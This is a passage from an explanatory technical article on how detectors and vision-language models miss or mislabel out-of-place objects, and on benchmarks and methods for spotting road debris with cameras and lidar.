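| Pasted object covers none of the original objects | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

The top row mixes expected changes with unexpected ones, since a pasted elephant that hides a chair should change the output. The bottom row is more informative. Its highest figure, 22.4%, comes from a threshold so strict that a box can fail by moving a pixel or two. Its lowest, 2.4%, comes from a threshold so lenient that a room with four objects could lose two of them and still pass with a score of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.95, losing one object counts as a change in any scene with fewer than 20 detections, but so do some small shifts of boxes. The 9% figure at that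 threshold is therefore a rough upper limit on how often an object elsewhere in the scene disappeared or changed label.

So a pasted object that covered nothing usually didn't change the other boxes. A rate of a few per cent is still odd, because an object on the far side of the room shouldn't affect them. But the sample was only 29 photographs, and the table doesn't show how often the detectors missed the pasted object itself, the effect that gave the paper its title.

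### Why one object can change another's label

Rosenfeld and his co-authors offer several explanations and do not claim to have separated them.

One possible explanation is that pasting in a cut-out leaves abrupt edges that no camera produces, so the image is unlike any in the detector's training set. Another is that the detector's feature grid is coarse. Moving an object a few pixels can push it over a cell boundary, and earlier research had found that small shifts sometimes change a network's output dramatically. This would explain why the detector found the elephant in some positions but not others.

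A third possible explanation is that older detectors delete overlapping boxes. For example, a confident "couch" box can suppress a weaker "chair" box in the same place. If the elephant hides part of the couch, the couch box's score may drop enough for the chair box to survive. The chair box may then suppress a neighbouring box, so the change can spread across the picture. YOLO26 skips this deletion step by default, so it should be less prone to such chains.

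Learned context is the explanation that most closely fits the cow and the remote. The features in 2018 detectors included information about the whole image, so a network can learn from them that remotes often appear with televisions, even without explicit rules about which objects go together.

Rosenfeld and colleagues favour feature interference as the explanation. A detector classifies an object from the features in a rectangle or a grid cell, and those features mix the object's own pixels with the ones around it. They tested this on a photograph of a partly visible cat that YOLOv3, an ancestor of YOLO26, had labelled a zebra, changing only pixels that weren't part of the cat. When they blanked every pixel outside the cat's box, the label stayed "zebra". When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat, it became "cat". Then they filled the area outside the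 box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog".

The test shows that pixels off the object, both inside and outside its box, can determine the label. But the test used a single photograph, and a blank or noisy background is unlike anything in the training set, so the "dog" label may reflect the effect of the noise more than how the detector behaves in ordinary rooms. The researchers suspect that feature interference is the root cause and that the apparent effects of context and occlusion are special cases of it, but they did not run an experiment that could confirm this.

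Later work has weakened the objection about pasted edges. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used an image generator to paint objects into street photographs instead of pasting cut-outs. When the same object, a robot, appeared at random places on the road, Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, missed it mostly in particular parts of the picture. Position mattered more than what the object was. *ContextShift* (2026) grades backgrounds by how often they occur with the object, and reports a suppression effect that persisted across several ways of changing the context. It also reports a simple remedy, since varying the context of objects during training improved the detectors.

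### The argument for a second look

Tsotsos gave Quanta Magazine a broader explanation. Most detectors are feed-forward, meaning that information passes through the layers once, from pixels to output. By the last layer, he said, "you have everything connected to everything", so a feature anywhere in the picture can interfere with any output.

According to Tsotsos, human vision handles a muddled first pass differently. People who glimpse a circle and a square, one red and one blue, often mix up the colours when asked for the square's, but they also tend to know that they are unsure. Given another look, they attend only to the square's colour. In his theory of selective tuning, a signal travels back down through the visual system after the first pass and weakens the features that come from other places. The next pass then carries information about the object with less interference from its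 surroundings. Rosenfeld and his colleagues expected that a similar mechanism would help with many of the failures they had found, but left building it for future work.

They also cited a 1972 study by the psychologist Irving Biederman, which found that people can recognise objects out of context but need more time. A second pass would produce that delay, but so would a single pass in which people waited for more evidence before accepting something unlikely. Studies of eye movements fit the idea of a second look a little better. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, cite work in which viewers paid more attention to objects that fitted a scene very well, and to objects that clashed with it, than to objects that fitted moderately.

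### The same weakness in vision-language models

VLMs have no fixed list of classes, but Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) found in *ORIC* that they make the same kind of errors. In one example, GPT-5 found the computer mouse in a picture of an office but said there was no train, although one was plainly visible. In another, it reported a ball on a baseball field where there was none.

They treat answering a question such as "Is there a train in the image?" as estimating P(a | q, I), the probability of the answer *a* (yes or no) given the question *q* and the image *I*. They split the image into the region that contains the object and the context around it. If the region makes yes and no look about equally likely, the context dominates. An office then makes the model more likely to answer that there is no train, and a baseball field makes it more likely to answer that there is a ball.

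Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose one office photograph in 200 contains a train, perhaps a toy, so the starting odds are 1 to 199. A blurred patch that is three times as likely with a train as without one raises the odds to 3 to 199, a probability of about 1.5%, so "no" is the sensible answer. A sharp patch that is 2,000 times as likely with a train raises the probability to 91%. A model that reasons like this will be right about most offices and wrong about the few with a blurry train. The account therefore explains errors on faint objects better than the error on the train in Li and colleagues' example, which they call prominent. Either the model's evidence from that region was weaker than a person's would be, or the model gave too much weight to the office setting.

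They also blame the way developers train and score models. If a wrong answer is penalized no more than an abstention, a model does best by guessing, and it bases its guess on the context.

### How ORIC builds its questions

The benchmark has 2,000 yes-or-no questions about COCO photographs, half of them about objects that are present. To find surprising objects, the researchers ranked the kinds of object in each photograph by the area they covered and took the smaller half as candidates. They gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects and asked whether each candidate was likely to be there too. They used the candidates that got a "no" in the questions. GPT-5 did not see the photograph at this stage, so its answers were based only on which objects usually appear together.

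For questions about absent objects, the researchers needed things that ought to be in the scene. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a phrase match, to find the photograph most similar to the one in question, then picked the absent objects whose names best matched that similar photograph. Of 300 questions checked by hand, six were faulty. Of the 150 about present objects, 82 involved a strong clash with the scene and 65 a borderline one, so a good part of the benchmark is only mildly surprising.

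A small trial that preceded the new benchmark used 50 questions from POPE, an older benchmark that also asks yes-or-no questions. The trial kept each photograph and correct answer but changed the object in the question. For a photograph of a baseball field, a question about a bat became one about a vehicle. Answers were scored by macro F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and the macro version averages it over the "yes" and "no" questions, so a model that always says "no" gets 33. Four models, including GPT-5, scored 96 to 100 on the original questions and about 58 to 61 on the changed ones.

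Low-level visual difficulty could still explain the fall, although Li and colleagues rule it out because the images are identical. The object in question changes, and a vehicle behind a baseball field may be small or half hidden where the bat was in plain view. Another of their swaps replaced an absent truck with an absent sheep in a picture of a cow, which tests whether a model can tell a sheep from a cow as well as whether the scene misleads it.

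The drop is smaller on the full benchmark. The best of 18 VLMs, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached a macro F1 of 79.55, and GPT-5 reached 78.61. Both scored about 88 on the full POPE, so the loss is around 9 points, compared with about 40 in the small trial. Qwen3-VL found 75% of the surprising objects and correctly classified 85% of the plausible absent ones as absent. The open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro had the opposite bias, finding 92% of the surprising objects but also reporting 45% of the absent ones as present.

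### Size or surprise

ORIC takes all its surprising objects from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph, so it mixes the effect of surprise with that of size, and small objects are hard to recognize in any setting. About 45% of the objects present in its images are small and 14% are large, compared with 28% and 37% in POPE. The paper reports recall separately for small, medium and large objects on both benchmarks, which makes it possible to separate the two effects.

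| Recall on present objects (%) | Small: POPE / ORIC | Medium: POPE / ORIC | Large: POPE / ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.0 / 70.0 | 89.7 / 77.7 | 96.4 / 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 78.2 / 67.9 | 88.5 / 71.7 | 94.3 / 84.3 |
| InternVL3-9B | 82.3 / 63.6 | 90.4 / 77.6 | 96.3 / 86.5 |
| Emu3-Chat | 68.2 / 38.7 | 81.0 / 56.6 | 94.2 / 72.0 |

Recall is lower on ORIC than on POPE within every size band. If Qwen3-VL had kept its POPE recall for each size, ORIC's mix of sizes would have lowered its overall recall by about 3 points, but it dropped by about 14. For GPT-5 the figures are 3 and 16. Size therefore accounts for perhaps a fifth of the loss on these two models. However, the bands are wide, and ORIC's objects may be nearer the bottom of each one. Less important objects in a photograph are also more likely to be blurred or cut off by the frame, which size bands don't capture.

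Questions about absent objects avoid this problem, since an absent object has no size. When the researchers chose the absent objects at random, Qwen3-VL correctly answered that they were absent 97% of the time and GPT-5 96%. When they chose objects that suited the scene, both models' accuracy fell to about 84%. This is cleaner evidence that expectation affects the answer, although some of those objects may also resemble something in the picture. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) found the same pattern with a different method. The models it tested did well on present objects and on random absent ones, but worse on absent objects that usually appear alongside those in the scene.

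Merlo and colleagues come closer to holding size fixed for objects that are present. They erased an object from a COCO photograph and had an image generator fill the same place with another of similar real-world size, which fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. They then gave each VLM the coordinates of that region and asked it to name what was there, so the model didn't have to search. Accuracy was about 0.8 for the original object or a new one of the same kind, 0.5 for a different object that fitted well and 0.4 for objects that fitted moderately or badly. The drop from 0.5 to 0.4 shows the scene's influence, which is fairly small. Most of the fall came from using a different kind of object, perhaps because the new objects were less common or because the scoring was strict (a model that said "truck" for a car got no credit).

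Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, also removed images in which the relevant object was small. They generated pictures such as a wooden boat in a bathroom and asked six questions about each. GPT-4.1 scored 86% on ordinary pictures and 62% on those with an object out of place, and people scored 96% on the whole set of odd pictures. This comparison too exaggerates the gap, because one of the six questions about ordinary pictures was so easy to guess that models given random noise instead of the picture got it right about 95% of the time. Of the five kinds of oddity, most models did best on objects out of place and worst on things in an impossible state or use, such as burning ice.

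Taken together, these tests support the claim that surprise by itself makes recognition harder, but by much less than ORIC's first trial suggested.

### Help from the surroundings

The same dependence on context often produces the right answer. When Merlo and colleagues covered the target with moderate noise, models still named about half of the original objects, but almost none of the replacements. They could identify a blurred laptop from the office around it. When the noise covered the surroundings instead, models got better at naming objects that clashed with the scene as the noise increased.

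How much context helps also depends on the model. *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) tested models on photographs of ordinary scenes and on the same photographs with everything except one object replaced with grey. The models had to choose the object's name from eight options. Without the background, LLaVA 1.5's accuracy rose from 62% to 71%, while InternVL3.5's fell from 91% to 76%. LLaVA 1.5 did better without the surroundings even though they were normal for these scenes. InternVL3.5 got a good deal of its accuracy from the surroundings, and could lose it when they are misleading.

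This makes it hard to train the weakness away, because a model that ignored context would no longer recognise the blurred laptop. Li and colleagues tried a gentler correction on Qwen3-VL. They used ORIC's method to make 600 new questions from photographs outside the benchmark, then trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which it writes several answers to each question and is rewarded for the better ones. Macro F1 on the benchmark rose from 79.55 to 82.79. Nearly all of the gain came from absent objects, which the model correctly denied seeing 90% of the time, up from 85%. Recall on surprising objects that were present rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%.

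### Models of 2026

The newest models in ORIC date from 2025. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, put similar questions to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They generated 124 scenes, each containing one out-of-place object, and made a second version of each scene in which they erased an object that belonged there. The three models answered 85% to 89% of the questions correctly, well ahead of the open models. Many of the questions came with a misleading remark, such as a claim that the user was certain the object wasn't there, so the errors reflect the effect of the text as well as the scene.

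A harder test is to notice that an expected thing is missing. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited 452 real photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. In October 2026 they asked nine models whether the part was visible. Here the rest of the object is the context, and a bicycle implies a handlebar even more strongly than a baseball field implies a ball.

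| | Correct on the original photograph (%) | Noticed the missing part (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1 | 70.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 54.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8 | 46.9 |
| Lowest of the nine (MiMo v2.6 Pro) | 96.2 | 39.6 |
| Human annotators | 100.0 | 97.6 |

The human score is slightly inflated because the researchers re-edited any picture that most annotators got wrong, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. All nine models missed the same 73 parts. When the models were wrong, they more often described the part as clearly visible than as hard to see.

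Luo and colleagues also looked for where the failure occurs inside a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell edited photographs from originals. The classifier was more accurate than the model's own answers, which suggests that the model encoded the relevant information but lost it before answering. They point out that the classifier may instead have learned to spot traces of the editing, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

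### Testing the second look

Some of these experiments also bear on Tsotsos's proposal. Many current VLMs can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them the chance to reconsider. In ORIC, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to think step by step lowered its macro F1 slightly, from 79.55 to 78.46. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, found a larger effect with the same model. They asked each question first without an image, to learn what the model would assume, and then with an image that contradicted the assumption. In one image, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114, and the question is what he wrote. The model stuck to its assumption in 43% of such cases, and in 48% when told to reason step by step. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 26% to 30%. More reasoning about the same features seems to make a model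 rely more on its assumption.

Giving the models new evidence works better. Luo and colleagues showed them a simulated detector report that correctly stated that the part had not been found. All nine models then noticed more missing parts, and more still when the report came after their first answer. Even so, each model still made between 44% and 85% of its original errors. Real detectors could not have supplied such a reliable report. Three open-vocabulary detectors given the part's name were not much better than chance at telling the edited photographs from the originals.

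Cropping out the surroundings comes closest to what selective tuning describes. In tests by Wang and colleagues, most models denied fewer of the odd objects when shown a crop of the object and its immediate neighbours, and fewer still when shown a crop of the object alone. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash still denied 7% to 13% of them in the cropped views. The researchers chose the crops knowing where the object was. Some models can now zoom into a photograph by themselves, but they have to choose the region, and they have little to guide that choice if they missed the object on the first pass.

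## Debris on the road that no class describes

A car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 27.8 + 27.8² ÷ (2 × 7) = 83 metres to stop. Suppose a box 30 cm wide is lying on the road 83 metres ahead. If the car's camera has a 60-degree view and takes images 2,048 pixels wide, its focal length is 1,024 ÷ tan 30° = 1,774 pixels. The box then appears 1,774 × 0.3 ÷ 83 = 6.4 pixels wide and covers about 41 of the image's two million pixels. If a detector shrinks the image to 640 pixels across, the box is only two pixels wide. Lidar beams 0.2 degrees apart land 29 cm apart at that distance, so only about one row and one column of them hit the box.

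The detectors tested on the elephant in the living room had a class for elephants, but many networks for street scenes have no class for a carton, a tyre or a pallet. These networks learn from Cityscapes, a set of 2,975 training photographs with 19 classes such as road, car and person. They perform semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and they lack even the label "other" that Uber's software used at Tempe. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) cites American figures in which road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

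### The Lost and Found videos

In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) released the first public dataset devoted to lost cargo and other small hazards. Working at the carmaker Daimler, they put objects such as pallets, tyres, balls and toy cars on streets and in car parks, then filmed them with a pair of cameras while driving towards them. They recorded 112 stereo videos with 37 types of obstacle. Annotators outlined the obstacles and the free road in every tenth frame, 2,104 frames in all. Nine of the objects in the test videos never appear in the training videos. *Lost and Found* excludes objects less than 5 cm high from its scores because a car can usually drive over them.

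Pinggera and colleagues' own method needs no class names. For each small patch of the image, it tests whether the patch is more likely to lie on a nearly level surface, like the road, or a nearly upright one, like the side of a box. The program calculates how the patch should shift between the left and right images in each case, and reports an obstacle if the upright surface fits clearly better. It could detect objects 5 cm high at 20 metres. The camera had a focal length of 2,300 pixels, so such an object is 5.8 pixels high in the image, about the size of the box in the example above. But a car with the same reaction time and brakes can stop within 20 metres only if it is travelling at about 40 km/h or less.

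The method also gets less information about distant objects. The cameras were 21 cm apart, so at 83 metres an object shifts by less than six pixels between the two images, and a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 14 metres. In one test scene, none of the methods compared detected a length of square timber, because it was too low.

Later benchmarks treated this geometric problem as one of recognising unfamiliar objects. Fishyscapes took 100 validation and 275 test images from Lost and Found. According to *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020), the selection avoids images with objects that Cityscapes already covers, such as people. Another part of Fishyscapes, Static, has objects pasted into Cityscapes photographs. SegmentMeIfYouCan added a set of web photographs of varied strange objects and a set of photographs of small obstacles that its makers placed on roads,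 some at night or in bad weather.

### Scoring a ranking of pixels

Anomaly segmentation marks the pixels of an image that belong to no known class. The program gives every pixel an anomaly score, and the benchmark ranks the pixels from highest to lowest score. It then calculates average precision as it would for an object detector, but counts pixels instead of boxes.

Take a small image with 20 obstacle pixels and 1,000 road pixels. As the threshold on the score comes down, the program flags more of both:

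| Threshold | Obstacle pixels flagged | Road pixels flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 2 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 16 | 16/32 = 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 76 | 19/95 = 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 | 20/1,020 = 0.02 | 1.00 |

Pixel-level AP multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that point and adds the products: 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.55, or 55%. The other standard measure, the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), is the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold is just low enough for the program to flag 95% of the obstacle pixels. In this example, the program flags 76 of the 1,000 normal pixels when it flags 19 of the 20 obstacle pixels, so FPR95 is 7.6%. Better programs have a higher AP and a lower FPR95.

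AP depends on how rare obstacles are. Random scoring would give an AP of about 2% here, the obstacles' share of the pixels, and an FPR95 of 95%.

### How a program can flag what it cannot name

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) collects scores for more than a dozen methods on Fishyscapes' 100 validation images from Lost and Found, so the main ideas can be compared.

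The simplest method flags a pixel when its top class gets a low softmax share. It fails because softmax can give a ladder the same 0.84 for "bicycle" as a real bicycle, so both get an anomaly score of 0.16. On the Fishyscapes images, the method has an AP of 6.0% and an FPR95 of 45.6%. Using the highest raw output before softmax separates the bicycle, at 6, from the ladder, at −2, and raises AP to 18.8%. But neither version flags an object that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class. Nekrasov and colleagues show a lidar network labelling a chair on the road as a vehicle with high certainty. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar network labelling an armchair as part of the road surface.

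Another approach, outlier exposure, shows the network strange objects during training. Engineers cut objects out of COCO or another collection, paste them into ordinary street photographs and train the network to be uncertain about them or to give them high anomaly scores. Among such methods in Yan and Elger's comparison, RPL+CoroCL has the lowest false-alarm rate, with an FPR95 of 2.5% and an AP of 70.6%. The network may, however, learn the look of pasted objects. RPL+CoroCL's AP rises to 92.5% on Fishyscapes Static, where the test objects are also pasted in, and Yan and Elger attribute such methods' strong results there to the artificial images.

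Li and colleagues make artificial obstacles from the road surface instead of using cut-outs. They choose a patch of road in a lidar scan and use a smooth random pattern to raise some of its points, as if something lumpy lay there. They keep the largest raised cluster and train the network to treat it as unknown. The lumps have no consistent shape, so the network cannot just memorise a few kinds of object. Ordinary training scans also contain unlabelled things, but Li and colleagues found these a poor substitute because most are bins, parking meters and lamps.

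Other methods use networks that divide an image into masks, each a region with a class name. Such a network might propose 100 masks, and each one gives every pixel a strength between 0 and 1. A pixel is suspicious if no mask with a known class gives it a high strength. Suppose the road mask has a class confidence of 0.95. A pixel of plain asphalt, with a strength of 0.98 in that mask, gets an anomaly score of 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.07. A pixel on the box, with a strength of 0.2 in the road mask and less in all others, gets 1 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.81. RbA, a method of this kind, reaches an AP of 61.0% without pasted objects and 70.8% with them. The approach fails if the road mask covers the box, which is more likely when the box is small.

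Yan and Elger try to recover such objects by looking for gaps in the road mask. They fill in the mask's outline and treat every gap inside it as a candidate. CLIP then compares each gap with phrases for the 19 known classes. A gap that clearly matches "car" or "person" gets a low anomaly score, and any other gets 0.99. This needs no further training and brings AP to 67.4%. Adding phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road" raises AP to 75.0%, the highest in their comparison. However, the method's FPR95 of 11.2% is more than four times that of RPL+CoroCL.

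A program can also measure how far a pixel's features lie from everything it saw in training. PixOOD, which de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, adapted for use in vehicles, works in these steps:

1. It cuts the image into patches 14 pixels wide and uses a general-purpose vision network to turn each patch into a list of numbers.
2. For each known class, it has stored 1,000 typical lists from the training images. It measures the distance from the new patch to the nearest of these.
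3. It combines this distance with the class's ordinary score and calculates how unusual the pair would be for a real member of that class.
4. It takes the class that explains the patch best. If even that class explains it badly, the patch gets a high anomaly score.

PixOOD therefore needs only normal street scenes for training. It ranked first on Lost and Found when de Martino and colleagues wrote in July 2026. Their smaller version has an AP of 87.5% and an FPR95 of 1.8% on 1,203 Lost and Found frames, counting only the road area. This isn't directly comparable with the 75.0%, since Fishyscapes uses a selection of the images.

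Some older methods redraw the scene from its known classes and flag whatever differs from the photograph. De Martino and colleagues note that these methods tend to raise false alarms on complex or repetitive textures.

### Results in photographs, and what they hide about size

The best AP on each image benchmark in Yan and Elger's comparison is high:

| Test images | Number | Best method | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) |
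|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, from Lost and Found | 100 | Yan and Elger's gap search | 75.0 | 11.2 |
| Fishyscapes Static, pasted objects | 30 | Mask2Anomaly (masks, pasted outliers) | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, small obstacles | 30 | RPL+CoroCL (pasted outliers) | 96.9 | 0.1 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, varied objects | 10 | Maskomaly (masks) | 94.1 | 2.8 |
| RoadAnomaly, animals, rocks and debris | 60 | RbA (masks, pasted outliers) | 85.4 | 6.9 |

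A lead of a few points in one table is weak evidence that a method is better, because these validation sets are small (one has only ten images) and published scores for the same method can differ widely. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) starts from Mask2Anomaly and reports that its method raised AP on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes from 46.0% to 69.5%. Yan and Elger list Mask2Anomaly itself at 69.4%.

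Pixel scores are a poor way to compare small obstacles with large ones, although the table suggests that both are equally easy to find. Suppose the road ahead has a sofa one metre square at 20 metres as well as the box at 83 metres. The sofa covers about 7,900 pixels and the box 41. A program that finds all of the sofa and none of the box has found 99.5% of the obstacle pixels. This passes the 95% mark, so its FPR95 can be perfect even though it missed the box. Pinggera and colleagues warned of this bias in 2016 and added a score that weights every obstacle equally. On that score, their method covered about 40% of the average obstacle at three false alarms per frame. Halving the image resolution hurt performance most on the smallest, most distant objects.

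The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of methods. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) tested nine single-image methods on Lost and Found. RbA had the highest average precision (AP), at 43.0%, but scored only 7.5% on a measure of how well the flagged regions match each separate obstacle. The method that uses the highest raw class score had an AP of 10.4% but led on the per-obstacle measure with 46.1%. Most obstacles in the paper's datasets are small. The per-obstacle measure is more relevant to a driver who wants to avoid every object, and even the best method on it matched less than half of an average obstacle.

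### False alarms beyond the road

A car's camera also captures sky, buildings and trees, but benchmarks for road obstacles usually score only the pixels on the road, or on the road and pavement. A program's mistakes elsewhere in the image therefore don't affect its score. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* scored only the drivable area, which was sensible because its task was to find obstacles on the road.

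In the toy example, adding 9,000 pixels of buildings and trees to the image could lower AP from 55% to about 3% while raising FPR95 only from 7.6% to 9.8%. This happens if 200 of the added pixels score above 0.9, 400 above 0.7 and 900 above 0.5, perhaps because of an odd shopfront. Precision at the top threshold then falls from 8/10 to 8/210.

De Martino and colleagues ran this test on real images by scoring the whole of each Lost and Found frame:

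| Version of PixOOD | AP, road area only (%) | AP, full frame (%) | FPR95, road area only (%) | FPR95, full frame (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the DINOv2 vision network | 87.46 | 0.20 | 1.81 | 70.49 |
| With the newer DINOv3 | 78.86 | 0.31 | 14.61 | 62.11 |

An AP of 0.20% is about what random scores would get if obstacles filled a square 65 pixels wide in each frame. The FPR95 is better than random, but catching 95% of the obstacle pixels still means flagging most of the scene.

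The result probably overstates the problem. Pinggera and colleagues' annotators outlined the free road and the obstacles on it but did not label every object elsewhere. If a skip or a market stall stands beside the road, the program may correctly flag it as belonging to none of the 19 classes, yet the full-frame test counts this as a false alarm. The program also doesn't need to act on such objects, so it could first find the road, as Yan and Elger's method does, and ignore anomalies elsewhere.

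However, human annotators mark the road area for the benchmark, while a car has to estimate it. If the estimate includes a strip of pavement, the false alarms there come back. If it leaves out the part of the road under a pallet, it leaves out the pallet too. Road-only scores don't include these estimation errors.

De Martino and colleagues also tested PixOOD on OSDaR-AR, a set of 1,800 railway images with computer-generated obstacles on the tracks, and scored every pixel. The best AP was 56.8%, with an FPR95 of 29.8%. Full-frame scores are therefore not always very poor, although these obstacles are artificial and railway scenery differs from city streets.

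### What lidar adds

Lidar should help detect debris because a box sticks up from the road whatever its colour or class. Nekrasov and colleagues built the STU dataset to test this, recording with eight cameras and a 128-beam lidar. Two of its 70 obstacle sequences contain objects they came across while driving, including a bucket on a motorway. They staged the other 68 on quiet roads with objects that do not occur in common training sets, from small items to chairs and surfboards.

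In the first tests, the best of five methods borrowed from image research had an average precision (AP) of only 5.2% and found about a sixth of the obstacles. It trained three networks and flagged points where they disagreed, but the individual networks were too often confident and wrong.

Later methods do much better, although obstacles are so rare in lidar scans that the scores need some translation.

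| Test | Method | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STU validation | Three networks that disagree | 6.9 | 37.3 |
| STU validation | REL (artificial outliers) | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| STU validation | LIDO (distance from known features) | 27.5 | 34.9 |
| STU validation | ReinSeg (LIDO plus cameras) | 35.7 | 10.6 |
| DriveOSS test | LIDO | 4.4 | 32.7 |
| DriveOSS test | Mask rejection | 12.6 | 100.0 |

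*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) introduces LIDO, which averages the features of each known class and flags points that lie far from all the averages, that get similar shares for several classes, or whose features are weak overall. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces REL. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) adds pictures from all eight cameras to LIDO and had the best published scores on the STU validation set in November 2026.

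Li and colleagues' method with the raised road patches reached an AP of 61.3% on STU's 51 test sequences, the highest on any part of STU. ReinSeg's 35.7% comes from the 19 separate validation sequences, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. However, the three-network method did slightly worse on the test set than on the validation set, so the test set doesn't look easier, and Li and colleagues' method is probably ahead.

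At an FPR95 of 10.6%, ReinSeg flags about 250 normal points for every obstacle point it finds. The validation set has 1,960 scans with 194 million points, of which only 87,499 belong to obstacles, about 45 per scan. To find 95% of these, ReinSeg also flags 20.6 million normal points, about 10,500 per scan, nearly all on the road surface. LIDO alone flags 67.5 million normal points. A car could not brake for each of these points, so a later step would have to group them and discard most of the groups. REL has almost the same FPR95 as ReinSeg but less than a third of its AP, because fewer of its top-ranked points are real obstacles.

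STU does not score the hardest cases. Its annotators labelled obstacles up to 150 metres away, but the scores cover only those within 50 metres that have at least five lidar points. The limit is 50 metres because the main training set has no labels beyond that distance. With the reaction time and braking from the opening example, a car can stop within 50 metres from about 73 km/h. The box at 83 metres would not count, and it would probably return too few points anyway. A thin chain or a gate's crossbar, like the ones robotaxis have hit, returns even fewer.

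*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to night, rain and snow. Its dataset has 12,661 lidar frames, each with six camera views, and includes obstacles such as ladders, shopping trolleys, backpacks and wooden boards. LIDO's AP fell to 4.4%. Rarity doesn't explain the drop, since the test frames have about 300 obstacle points each, far more than STU's. Bad weather probably doesn't explain all of it either, because more than three quarters of the obstacle points come from clear scenes.

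Mask rejection had the highest AP on DriveOSS, 12.6%, but also the worst possible FPR95. Some obstacle points ranked near the top, but more than 5% of them scored so low that a threshold low enough to catch 95% of obstacle points also flagged every normal point. Such a method finds a few obstacles well but would be useless where nearly all of them must be found.

DriveOSS also tests open-set segmentation, in which a program must label points from known classes, such as roads, cars and people, and mark everything else as unknown. Yan and colleagues set each method's threshold to catch 95% of obstacle points in the validation scenes, then applied it to the test scenes. For each class, they measured the overlap between the program's labels and the correct ones. LIDO's average overlap on known classes fell from 41.0% to 23.0% when it also had to look for unknowns, because it relabelled many ordinary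 points as unknown. Its overlap on the obstacles was 1.1%.

Like the road-only scoring of images, the lidar benchmarks STU and DriveOSS leave a gap in what they test. Both ignore points on objects such as parking meters or benches, which are outside the known classes but harmless beside the road, so they don't penalize a program for flagging them.

### Cameras, video and speed

Combining lidar with cameras improves ReinSeg's scores but makes it modestly slower. Each scan takes 45.9 milliseconds to process, compared with 30.9 for LIDO, which reduces the rate from 32.3 to 21.8 scans per second. A car at 100 km/h travels about 40 cm in the extra 15 milliseconds.

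Much of the improvement comes from retraining and extra layers rather than from the pictures. Zhang and colleagues first retrained LIDO on STU's own scans, which raised AP from 27.5% to 30.0%. Adding ReinSeg's extra layers without pictures raised it to 33.0%, and adding the pictures raised it to 35.7%. When they gave the finished system pictures from a different point on the same drive, AP fell only to 35.0%. ReinSeg shrinks each picture to 448 pixels across and then to 112 tokens, so a small piece of debris would nearly vanish. The pictures seem mainly to help the system recognise normal surroundings, such as kerbs and rough ground, which it would otherwise flag.

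Adding cameras can also make detection worse. ReinSeg lets camera images change the lidar features by at most a tenth of their size. Without this limit, its AP dropped to 18.4%. On DriveOSS, Yan and colleagues added cameras to two lidar networks. One became much better at ranking obstacle points above normal ones with three of the five scoring methods, and slightly worse with the other two. Its AP stayed below 2%, and its processing time rose from 85 to 180 milliseconds, too slow for ten scans a second. The other became only 2 milliseconds slower, but its AP fell with every scoring method. Both networks had improved at naming known classes on familiar roads, but this did not reliably help them detect objects outside those classes.

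Video can help separate obstacles from false alarms, because a real obstacle stays in place from frame to frame while many false alarms flicker. Rai and colleagues adapted SAM 2, a large model that outlines objects in video, and reduced FPR95 on Lost and Found to 6.2%, from 22.8% for the best single-image method. AP rose from 43.0% to 57.8%. However, the adapted model scored only 15.1% on the per-obstacle measure, a third of the best single-image method's score. In tests on another dataset, its AP fell from 65.3% with two frames to 42.6% with four and 16.9% with eight.

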